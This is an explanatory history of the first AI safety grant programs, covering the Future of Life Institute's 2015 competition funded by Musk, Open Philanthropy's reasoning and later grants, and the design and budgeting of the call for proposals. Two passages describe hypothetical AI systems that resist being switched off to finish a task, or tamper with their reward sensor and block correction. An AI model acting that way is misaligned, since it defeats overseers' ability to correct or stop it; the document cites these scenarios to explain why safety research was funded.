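# The first grant programs for technical AI safety research, 2015–2017

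## AI safety research before 2015, and how research grants work

AI safety research aims to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including future systems far more capable than current ones, from causing serious unintended harm. In 2014 two small institutes did nearly all of it. In January 2015 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to fund this research worldwide. FLI spent the first part of the money on an open competition, which funded 37 projects. According to FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, this was the first peer-reviewed grants program aimed at keeping AI safe. Open Philanthropy added $1.186 million to the competition. Over the next two years it made larger grants of its own to a research institute in Berkeley, university laboratories and OpenAI, then a young nonprofit.

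The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, and the physicist Max Tegmark was its president. Almost everyone who worked there was unpaid, according to *Making a Difference*, FLI's annual report for 2015.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, a foundation. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started Good Ventures in 2011. According to the encyclopedia entry *Open Philanthropy*, the partnership took that name in 2014 and began to operate independently in 2017. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures held the money and paid it out.

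### What AI safety meant in 2014

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, wrote *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) with Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The paper described AI safety much as researchers understood it when the grants began. The three wrote that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning methods for reaching any given goal. They wanted part of the field to study whether a system would do what people wanted.

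They took their plainest example from Russell's textbook. A designer instructs a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its own dirt container, so it repeatedly tips the dirt onto the floor and cleans it up again. It has followed its instruction, but the floor is no cleaner than before. The designer should have asked for a clean floor.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that if a machine's environment satisfies assumptions φ, its behavior will satisfy requirements ψ. Russell and colleagues pointed out that such a machine can still do harm. The assumptions may be false in the real world, so a cleaner that is provably safe on level floors may still fall down a staircase. The requirements may also be wrong, as they were for the robot and its dirt. More proofs will not fix wrong requirements, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable"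 to check ψ against.

AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its designers or users want. Russell and colleagues still put "aligning" in quotation marks. A better-worded instruction may be enough to align a vacuum cleaner, but they doubted that writing one would be practical for a powerful system that acts across many areas of life. Even translating a body of law literally into a goal for a machine was far beyond the techniques of the time. It would also have worked badly, because legislators write laws for people who already share background values and apply the law flexibly.

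AI safety also includes security, which means keeping intruders from manipulating a system, and control, which means making sure people can correct a running system or switch it off. Russell and colleagues cited a theoretical argument that future systems will become harder to control as they become more capable. If a system selects whatever actions best complete its task, those could include actions that prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would keep it from finishing.

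"Technical" AI safety research is the part of this work that belongs to computer science and mathematics. Russell and colleagues listed a much broader set of priorities, including forecasts of the job market, legal liability for driverless cars and the control of autonomous weapons. The 2015 competition also funded some work on these broader topics.

### Who worked on the problem

Two organisations did almost all AI safety work in 2014, and they spent $1.75 million between them. These figures come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the website of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI.

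The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent about $0.95 million of it on research in mathematics and computer science. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford spent the other $0.8 million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed FHI, which was part of the university's Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School. FHI mainly studied what AI Impacts calls macrostrategy, roughly how choices made now affect humanity's long-run prospects. It also did some technical work, but the tally includes its whole budget under strategy. By this count, MIRI's roughly $0.95 million was all the spending on technical AI safety research in 2014.

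A field that small could support only one research program. MIRI had a fairly narrow technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and was then spreading through the rest of AI. In 2014, a student who wanted to work on the safety of neural networks would have had trouble finding anyone employed to study it.

MIRI's figure comes from its own fundraising page and FHI's from a conversation, so neither is audited. More importantly, AI Impacts counted only organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) from machines more intelligent than people. It left out computer scientists who worked on related problems for other reasons. Russell and colleagues mention an example of such work, an operating-system kernel called seL4, which its developers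 checked mathematically against a formal specification. The $0.95 million therefore covers one small community's spending, which was far less than the world spent on making software reliable. AI Impacts' choice also affects any measure of later growth, because a verification researcher who won an FLI grant in 2015 was then counted for the first time, even if he had studied similar questions for years.

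### How a research grant works

A grant usually begins with a call for proposals, in which a funder publicly invites applications for research money and sets out the rules. Many funders call this a request for proposals, or RFP. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes a fairly ordinary procedure, and FLI modelled its reviewing on that of the large American science funders.

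The applicant is a principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project and is responsible for it. For a small project, FLI first asked for a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a curriculum vitae. A panel screened these and invited some applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, with a detailed budget. Two stages save work because most applicants don't have to write a full proposal and reviewers have fewer of them to read.

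Other experts in the field then judged the merit of the full proposals, a process called peer review. FLI kept the reviewers' identities secret, as is standard, so that they could be frank. Finally, a panel of scientists met to choose the winners by ranking the proposals. The panel could also adjust the budgets.

Under the rules in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), grant money goes to the investigator's university or nonprofit rather than to the investigator personally, and administrators there pay it out as the work proceeds. Musk's money first went into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor or an adviser recommends grants. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation managed the fund, and FLI told it which projects to support. Grants mostly pay for people's time. FLI allowed grantees to pay the salaries of students and researchers and to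 buy professors out of some of their teaching, with modest sums for travel, computers and supplies.

Overhead is the share of a grant that a university keeps for general costs, such as buildings and administration. FLI capped it at 15 percent. Seven of the 37 awards in 2015 were for exactly $200,000. If a university calculated overhead as a percentage of the whole grant, it could keep at most $30,000 of such an award, leaving $170,000 for the research.

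Grantees then submit a narrative and financial report each year. FLI used these reports to decide whether to continue multi-year grants, and warned applicants that its committee would probably end some grants, reduce others, and might increase a few.

FLI offered two kinds of grants. A project grant was for one defined piece of research by a small team, and FLI expected these grants to range from $100,000 to $500,000 over two or three years. A center grant, of up to about $1.5 million, was meant to fund a new research center with its own program.

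### Open competitions and general support

An open competition lets a funder discover people it has never heard of. FLI required no academic credentials and compared applicants' plans on the same criteria. The weakness is that applicants write their plans before the work begins, so a researcher who finds after six months that the idea is poor still has a grant for that idea.

General support is money an organisation may spend as it sees fit. With no single plan to review, the funder has to judge the quality of the organisation's past work, its leaders' judgment, and how closely its aims match the funder's own, which requires a longer acquaintance. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, Open Philanthropy's staff had talked informally with MIRI for a number of years before MIRI received $500,000 in 2016. When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant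 in 2017, at $3.75 million over three years, it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, and MIRI expected to spend most of the money on salaries. An institute with that kind of support can drop a failing line of research without asking permission, but it also comes to depend heavily on one funder's continued good opinion.

Some grants set a broad purpose and let the researchers choose what to study within it. In 2016, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch a Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell.

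### Counterfactual effect and field-building

Grantees might have written some of their papers without the grant, so a list of those papers does not measure the grant's effect. The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a professor wins $200,000 for a project that had a 40 percent chance of finding another backer. On average, the grant is responsible for 60 percent of the project, plus whatever the other backer does with the money it did not have to spend.

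A funder can only estimate what would have happened without its grant. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains Open Philanthropy's estimate for the 2015 competition. Musk had capped his contribution to the round at $6 million, so the additional projects were very unlikely to get money from the round unless Open Philanthropy paid. Its staff also thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects could have found money elsewhere, which would reduce the grant's counterfactual effect on research output. Open Philanthropy did not try to quantify that reduction.

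Open Philanthropy went ahead partly for field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number, skill and standing of people working on a subject, beyond the results of any one project. Its staff worried, for instance, that talented applicants might be discouraged by a rejection and lose interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy hoped the Berkeley center would give curious researchers somewhere to learn about the subject, and that they might then build careers on it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would give the work a secure place within mainstream AI research.

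By this reasoning, a grant can be worth making for its field-building benefits even if the project yields little or someone else would have paid for it. But those benefits arrive late and have many causes, so a funder that relies on them can defend almost any grant for years before there is evidence. Open Philanthropy acknowledged part of this problem in 2015, when it wrote that it did not expect to be able to say with confidence how successful the funded projects were.

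### Timeline, 2015–2018

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) reported Musk's pledge on 15 January 2015, shortly after a Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference in Puerto Rico. The call for proposals followed a week later, and applicants then had 38 days to submit a first proposal. The competition dates below come from FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015), and the dates of later grants come mostly from the records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Those records give different dates for one grant, to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), a university laboratory. Good Ventures lists it under May 2017, and Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) lists it under July. The Open Philanthropy grants of 2016 and 2017 in the table total about $43.6 million, of which OpenAI received $30 million.

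| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2015 | News of Musk's pledge to FLI | $10 million |
| 22 January 2015 | FLI publishes its call for proposals | about $6 million on offer |
| 1 March 2015 | Deadline for initial proposals | |
| 17 May 2015 | Deadline for full proposals, by invitation only | |
| Late June 2015 | Review panel meets; Open Philanthropy settles its contribution | $1.186 million |
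| 1 July 2015 | FLI announces 37 awards | about $7 million |
| 1 September 2015 | Grant period starts | |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI, general support | $500,000 |
| 29 August 2016 | Open Philanthropy grant to Berkeley for the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 over five years |
| 31 August 2016 | One-year FLI projects end | |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy grant to OpenAI, general support | $30 million over three years |
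| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy grant to Stanford for the work of Percy Liang, a computer scientist | $1,337,600 over four years |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy grant to FLI, general support | $100,000 |
| May or July 2017 | Open Philanthropy grant to MILA | $2.4 million over four years |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy grant to MIRI, general support | $3.75 million over three years |
| 31 August 2018 | Multi-year FLI projects end | |

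## Deciding to fund a field that barely existed

Musk pledged $10 million ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended. Open Philanthropy's staff began looking into AI in January 2014, joined the FLI competition about eighteen months later, and made AI a major priority only in May 2016. Both funders relied on an open letter that leading AI researchers had signed, but they drew different conclusions from it.

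### Musk's pledge

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics to look for promising research directions. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists attended, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. CSER reported that Musk, already one of its advisers, took part.

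The open letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, lists among its signatories research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought. Musk said he was donating because he agreed with the researchers who signed it. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted.

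Musk set a few conditions on how FLI could spend the money and otherwise left the details to others. Deferring to experts is a quick, sensible shortcut for a donor who is not an AI researcher, but the letter was broad enough that a researcher could sign it while thinking only of reliable driverless cars. Open Philanthropy's 2015 cause report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, said that the staff did not know how many signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI.

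### How Open Philanthropy changed its mind

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who helped lead Open Philanthropy, had known about the subject since 2007 and had been a public sceptic. He described his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016). In 2012 he had published a long critique of MIRI. He thought MIRI was wrong to assume that future AI systems would be "agents", which choose and carry out actions to reach a goal, because engineers might instead build "tools", which only give people information. He also noticed that almost no experts endorsed MIRI's arguments, and he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish.

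Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly took no interest in the risks, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, and didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines much more intelligent than people could escape human control. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it got much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern. Karnofsky read the published criticisms and found them unconvincing. None of the AI researchers who criticised the book used his own argument about tools and agents.

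Open Philanthropy paused its investigation when it heard about the Puerto Rico conference, and sent two representatives. Karnofsky did not think the open letter clearly endorsed Bostrom's arguments, but it mattered to him that the people most likely to know a decisive objection had met and not raised one. In its 2015 cause report, Open Philanthropy also argued that if the signatories had not thought about loss of control, that was itself a reason to worry, because the people best placed to examine the risk were not examining it. By this reasoning the letter supported funding whether or not its signatories had considered the risk, which makes it weaker evidence than it first appears.

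In March 2015 Open Philanthropy made AI a priority but ranked it below biosecurity, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Few organisations worked on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy's staff did not know what would be left to fund after Musk's gift. They followed the FLI competition closely, contributed to it, and then hired Daniel Dewey, who had helped run it, to survey the field.

Karnofsky announced the larger commitment in May 2016. Measured by senior staff time, he called it a bigger "bet" than Open Philanthropy was making on any other subject that year. In Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, the staff expected to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Karnofsky was not sure they would find any very large AI grants to make.

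### Importance: a one-in-ten chance within 20 years

Open Philanthropy compared subjects on three criteria: importance (how many people a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it), and tractability (how much difference additional work could make). Karnofsky applied each criterion to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that shares its main title with the 2015 report.

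His case for importance depended on what he called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more specific definition, which an AI technology could meet in any of these ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop another technology that drives such a transition.
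- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It drives such a transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Under this definition, AI could be transformative without being conscious or matching people at everything.

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent. He needed a probability of this size because in 2012 he had rejected the argument, made by some of MIRI's supporters, that the stakes were so great that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation.

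Part of the evidence came from surveys. Muehlhauser (2015) reviewed them for Open Philanthropy in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* and found only one with a reasonable choice of respondents. In that survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Probability that the machine exists | Median year | Mean year |
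|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The respondents disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 110 years for the 50 percent date. Karnofsky suspected that most had answered off the cuff. Muehlhauser's own 70 percent confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he said he might have answered 15 to 90 on another day. 80,000 Hours' *Is now the time to do something about AI?* (2016) argued that such a wide range was itself worrying, because it left a significant chance of human-level AI within 20 years.

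Karnofsky gave more weight to recent progress in deep learning. In a standard test of image recognition, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for a trained person. Related methods had also improved speech recognition and produced programs that learned to play Atari games and Go. This progress bore on a disagreement among the people he talked to about whether each human skill needs its own algorithm or a few general methods cover most skills. If each skill needs its own, transformative AI requires a very large number of separate discoveries and is probably far off, but with general methods, one to three more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning might be enough. Karnofsky thought the evidence was compatible with either view.

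Karnofsky relied on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other early-career researchers, they listed the main unsolved problems in AI. None of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error, and the group's combined views pointed to a probability of 10 percent or more. Open Philanthropy did not publish the list, so outsiders could not check the most important evidence for the figure. Karnofsky acknowledged this and wrote that he did not expect the essay to convince them. For comparison, he gave a probability of 5 percent or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

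Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10 percent by 2036, which is still a decade away. As of October 2026, no AI system has clearly met Karnofsky's definition, but the leading systems are far more general than the image classifiers and game players he cited in 2016. That favours a possibility he had left open, that a few general methods cover most skills. On that evidence, his minimum of 10 percent does not look too high.

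Karnofsky expected the effects of transformative AI to be mostly good, so a high chance of its arrival did not by itself make AI risk important. He worried about misuse, for example by authoritarian governments or terrorists, and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He doubted a catastrophic accident was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions. But he thought the potential damage far exceeded anything at stake in Open Philanthropy's work on American policy, where the best outcomes might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

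A 10 percent chance that the work matters within 20 years reduces its expected value to a tenth, but Karnofsky judged that the larger stakes more than made up for this. A grant's expected value also depends on how likely transformative AI is to go badly and how likely the grant is to help prevent that. He gave no figures for either, so readers could agree with his 10 percent and still reach a very different estimate of a grant's value.

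### Neglectedness: what Musk's gift left undone

Karnofsky thought there was a fairly strong case that the field was neglected. MIRI and FHI were still very small, while OpenAI's backers alone had committed $1 billion to a new AI laboratory. Few people at the small institutes had much experience of mainstream machine learning, and researchers with that experience had little professional incentive to study long-term risks. In Vanian's *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (2015), Dewey said most AI research was like the work of a nuclear plant engineer who tries to make the reactor more efficient, rather than one who makes sure it doesn't blow up.

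Musk's gift complicated this judgment. During 2015, Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced him had also convinced other donors, and that the field might stop being neglected just as he came to see its value. By May 2016 he was less concerned, because Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private donor on that scale. Government funders had some interest but seemed heavily constrained. Karnofsky still acknowledged that the big AI laboratories might do all the relevant work themselves, which would make Open Philanthropy's grants unnecessary.

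### Tractability: finding something to work on

Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been tractability. He changed his mind partly because researchers had shown him specific problems they could already work on. One concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. DeepMind had built a system that learned Atari games this way, with the game score as its reward. A much more capable system, acting outside a game, might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, fix the reading at the maximum, and prevent anyone from switching the system off or undoing the change.

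A system could find a trick that correctly solved the problem its designers had set, and testing might not reveal this, because in the laboratory the system might not yet know enough about the world to find the trick. Researchers could already try to design a learner that pursues a real goal even though it can observe that goal only indirectly. Karnofsky also listed inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's goals from its behavior, and methods that cope with distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use.

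These problems gave researchers something to do, but there were few grants ready to make. Karnofsky expected that finding more would take a lot of staff time, which was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy. He also still thought there were "real questions" about how much work was worth doing at that point. But he decided that reasonable potential was enough, given how important and neglected the subject was. AI therefore became a priority despite a mediocre result on one of the three criteria.

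### The case against funding

Karnofsky and his colleagues set out most of the objections themselves. They had looked for sophisticated critics and found few, so many of the arguments against the decision are recorded mainly in the funder's own words.

One objection was that the work was premature. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. A stronger version of the argument is that researchers in 2016 did not know how transformative AI would work, and later researchers with the actual systems in front of them would probably do the same job faster and better. Open Philanthropy had conceded in its 2015 report that early work might prove redundant.

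Karnofsky replied that the argument is much weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and that a field takes a long time to mature. His reply is strong if transformative AI arrives early, because the systems are then more likely to resemble those of 2016. If it is a century away, most of the benefit has to come from field-building, which a funder could start several decades later.

Critics also pointed out that AI researchers had been wrong before. Muehlhauser read histories of the field and concluded that hype had peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts predicted human-level AI in the medium term, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. Karnofsky admitted there was a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early forecasts. He thought one such period was reason to discount researchers' optimism somewhat,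 but not to ignore it.

In 2015, funders of AI safety research had no reliable way to tell which work was useful, because they could not observe the systems they hoped to make safe. They had no equivalent of the infections a vaccine funder can count. A research program could produce respectable papers for twenty years without affecting the risk. In its account of the FLI grant, GiveWell called this the most significant risk to the grant's success and wrote that it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter.

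Open Philanthropy supported a variety of approaches and let technical experts choose among proposals. It would not have joined the FLI competition if nontechnical staff had been choosing the winners. But Karnofsky had also concluded that no academic field contained the relevant expertise on long-term AI risk. Machine learning researchers could judge whether a project was competent and original, but had no special ability to judge whether it would matter in 2036. Karnofsky also argued that work on these problems might improve present-day systems and would bring more technically skilled people into the field. Those benefits are easier to observe, but a project could produce both without reducing the long-term risk.

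**Attention might bring bad regulation.** Musk's pledge produced headlines such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). Karnofsky thought such publicity could lead governments to regulate AI before anyone understood the risks, slowing useful technology or driving research abroad. It could also turn AI researchers against the subject. He was particularly wary of paying people to study misuse, because they would have an incentive to draw attention to it.

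In 2015 Open Philanthropy guessed that, on balance, its funding would make bad regulation less likely. It reasoned that governments might regulate AI anyway, and would do so more sensibly if someone had studied the options. Technical research seemed especially safe, since governments might see less need to intervene if computer scientists were visibly dealing with the problem. By 2016 Karnofsky also thought the subject already had so much publicity that premature regulation was a risk whatever Open Philanthropy did. He was open to funding analysts who would argue against regulation. The staff presented these arguments as guesses about politics. The arguments gave Open Philanthropy a reason to prefer technical grants, but little justification for publicity.

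The funders were too close to the field. The three advisers behind the 10 percent estimate were Karnofsky's close friends. He had met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and included many of the people most worried about AI. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines, had previously run MIRI. Open Philanthropy disclosed further ties to particular applicants when it made grants. Even honest, well-informed people in such a circle can make each other more confident than the evidence warrants, and Karnofsky himself worried about an "echo chamber".

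In his defence, Karnofsky argued that friendship had given him access to long, detailed technical discussions that he could not have had with strangers. He also tried to check the conclusions with people outside the circle. In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well for a conversation, making a special effort to include sceptics, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of them were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, and most seemed generally supportive.

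The check was worth making, but weak. Most of the researchers had not thought much about the risks, so their support added little to what the advisers had already told Karnofsky. A few well-known researchers whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were confidential, so nobody else could read the objections. Open Philanthropy could have paid a few informed critics to examine the list of unsolved problems and publish their own probabilities. This would have tested the part of the estimate that relied most on friends.

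## Writing the call for proposals

FLI had its call for proposals ready a week after the news of Musk's pledge because Max Tegmark had run research competitions before. He and the physicist Anthony Aguirre founded the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) in 2006, according to FQxI's *How we make a difference*. FQxI funds speculative physics, and FLI reused much of its grant procedure, often word for word.

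The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has two versions of the call on its website. The one published with the list of winners advises applicants to look at projects from "prior Large Grant programs". FQxI had run such programs and FLI had not, so this version is probably the earlier draft.

### Which research qualified

FLI would only fund research that explicitly aimed to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial" rather than more capable. Companies and government agencies already paid for research on capability, so Musk's money would have added little there. But many changes that make AI more robust or beneficial also make it more capable. One winning project concerned program synthesis, in which a user gives a few examples of what a program should do and the computer writes it. Existing synthesizers interpreted users' examples too literally. Someone who wanted a word starting with "a" might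 get back just the letter "a". A synthesizer that infers what the user meant is better aligned and also a more capable product.

Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, repeated this test almost word for word and referred readers to the Future of Life Institute's website for examples. The institute's examples ranged from proofs about software to labor-market forecasts and summer schools for graduate students. In what looks like the later version of the call, the institute added that a project could qualify even if its topic wasn't on the list. This reassured people with unusual ideas but did not help a machine learning researcher decide whether ordinary work on reliability counted.

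FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could study advanced AI directly or work on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step. The near-term option let in researchers who had good methods but no particular views about superintelligence. It also let almost anyone who worked on reliability claim priority, and reviewers could hardly test that claim.

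### Impact per dollar

FLI asked reviewers to rate each eligible proposal by its expected positive impact per dollar. It listed eight things for them to consider:

1. intellectual merit, rigor and originality
2. the likelihood of success multiplied by the importance of success
3. the likelihood of opening up new lines of research
4. feasibility in the time available
5. the qualifications of the team
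6. the grant's contribution to someone's career
7. cost-effectiveness
8. outreach to other researchers and the public

The first seven also appear, in nearly the same words, in FQxI's *FAQs*. FLI added outreach.

Multiplying likelihood by importance allows a funder to back long shots. Suppose one project has a 10 percent chance of producing a result worth 100 units, and another has an 80 percent chance of producing a result worth 10. The long shot has the higher expected value, 10 units against 8. But if the long shot costs $200,000 and the safer project costs $100,000, the safer project is the better buy, because it returns 8 expected units per $100,000 and the long shot returns 5. FLI made this distinction when it asked for scientific return "per dollar rather than per proposal".

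FLI's list of eight considerations worked better as a reminder of what to think about than as a formula, because nobody had real numbers to put into such a calculation and FLI gave the considerations no weights. Two reviewers could both follow the instructions and rank the same proposals quite differently if one cared most about rigor and the other cared most about new lines of research.

FLI wanted qualified teams, but it also wanted to bring in people who had never worked on AI safety. In the draft with the leftover phrase, it asked every applicant for publications relevant to the proposed research, which few people could have had. In the other version, it made these optional and said it wanted to encourage researchers to enter new areas.

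The emphasis on cost pushed budgets down. In its answers to applicants' questions, the Future of Life Institute said there was no maximum request, but warned that too high a budget could price a proposal "out of the market". It later encouraged finalists to cut their budgets towards $100,000 or less.

### A poor fit for government funders

FLI told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for corporate research funding or for grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, or DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. FLI wanted to increase the difference each grant made by excluding projects that someone else would fund.

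FQxI had already used this rule for physics. It appears in *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information*, an FQxI call that Mladiinfo reposted. The Quantum Times (2012) gave the call's deadline as January 2013. FQxI normally pays for only 15 to 40 percent of a scientist's time because it worries that unconventional work can damage a young physicist's chances of tenure. FLI did not limit the share of a scientist's time it would fund.

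A rule that limits grants to work federal agencies would not fund is hard to enforce. When FQxI announced its first grants, a writer for Discover praised the list but thought almost all of the projects could get money from the NSF or another federal agency, though perhaps with more difficulty. FLI modeled its peer review on that of the same agencies, so its reviewers had to find proposals that met a federal standard of rigor but that a federal agency would turn down. This makes sense if the agency would object to the subject or the long time horizon, but not if it would object to the quality of the work, which should concern FLI too.

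Federal agencies' interests also change. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) mentions a new DARPA program on "explainable artificial intelligence". In 2015, FLI had funded Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University to work on AI systems that explain their decisions. Two years later, DARPA would have been an obvious funder for a similar project.

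### Grant sizes and the expected split

Both versions of the call offered project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000, but the maximum for center grants was $1.5 million in one and $2 million in the other. FLI wanted centers only for AI policy. A center would list possible policies, choose criteria for judging them, such as whether anyone could verify compliance, and then work out which policies best met them. FLI expected this last step to be most of the work because it required detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each policy.

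FLI expected to spend very roughly 50 percent of the $6 million on computer science ($3 million), 20 percent on policy ($1.2 million), 15 percent on law, ethics and economics ($900,000), and 15 percent on education ($900,000). The policy share was less than the lower of the two published maximums for a single center. FLI said that the number and quality of applications would determine the actual split, so the percentages mainly served to show lawyers, economists and teachers that they had a real chance.

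### How the money reached researchers

The donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation checked each winner's institution before it sent any money. This arrangement suited FLI's volunteers, and FQxI used it too. According to the John Templeton Foundation's description of FQxI's program on the physics of information, FQxI ran the call and the selection, while FQxI's fund at the same community foundation handled legal checks, payments and financial reports.

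The arrangement meant more paperwork for applicants. A foreign university had to show it was equivalent to an American nonprofit by supplying its charter or founding law and a list of its key staff and board members. Public universities also had to sign an affidavit. Independent researchers could enter the first round on their own, but before submitting a full proposal they needed an institution to receive the money. A university applicant needed the department head's signature and a host in the department whose own post would outlast the grant.

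The 15 percent cap on overhead left more of the money for research. Suppose a university normally adds 55 percent to a project's direct costs, the costs of the research itself. With a 15 percent rate, a $250,000 grant covers about $217,000 of direct costs. At the university's normal rate, the same research would cost the funder about $337,000. FLI used a version of this argument when it asked finalists to keep their budgets low.

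The university has to make up the difference from other funds, so an investigator may have to persuade administrators to accept a grant that doesn't cover their usual charges. FLI also did not say what the 15 percent was a percentage of. FQxI specifies direct costs, which would allow about $26,000 of overhead on a $200,000 award, compared with $30,000 if the percentage applied to the whole award. The difference is small, but a grants office has to know which basis applies before it can approve a budget.

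### Two million dollars a year

One condition on Musk's $6 million caused more trouble than the overhead cap. According to GiveWell, FLI had to support $2 million of research in each of three years. Projects could last one, two or three years, and most applicants asked for about the same amount each year. FLI chose all the winners at once, so no new project would start when a one-year project ended.

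An invented example at one-tenth of the real scale shows the problem. The fund has $600,000 and can pay out $200,000 a year.

| Project | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one year) | $40,000 | | | $40,000 |
| B (two years) | $40,000 | $40,000 | | $80,000 |
| C (three years) | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| D (three years) | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
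| Spent | $200,000 | $160,000 | $120,000 | $480,000 |
| Left over | $0 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |

Suppose a fifth good project, E, needs $40,000 a year for three years. It would cost exactly the $120,000 left over, but the fund has to reject it because the first year's money has run out.

If the first-year budget is fully committed, the fund leaves 2*x* + *y*/2 unspent, where *x* is the total awarded to one-year projects and *y* the total awarded to two-year projects. Each dollar awarded to a one-year project uses a dollar of first-year money that could have started a three-year project worth three dollars, so two dollars go unspent. Each dollar awarded to a two-year project uses 50 cents of first-year money that could have started a three-year project worth $1.50, so 50 cents go unspent. FLI could spend the full $6 million only if every project lasted three years.

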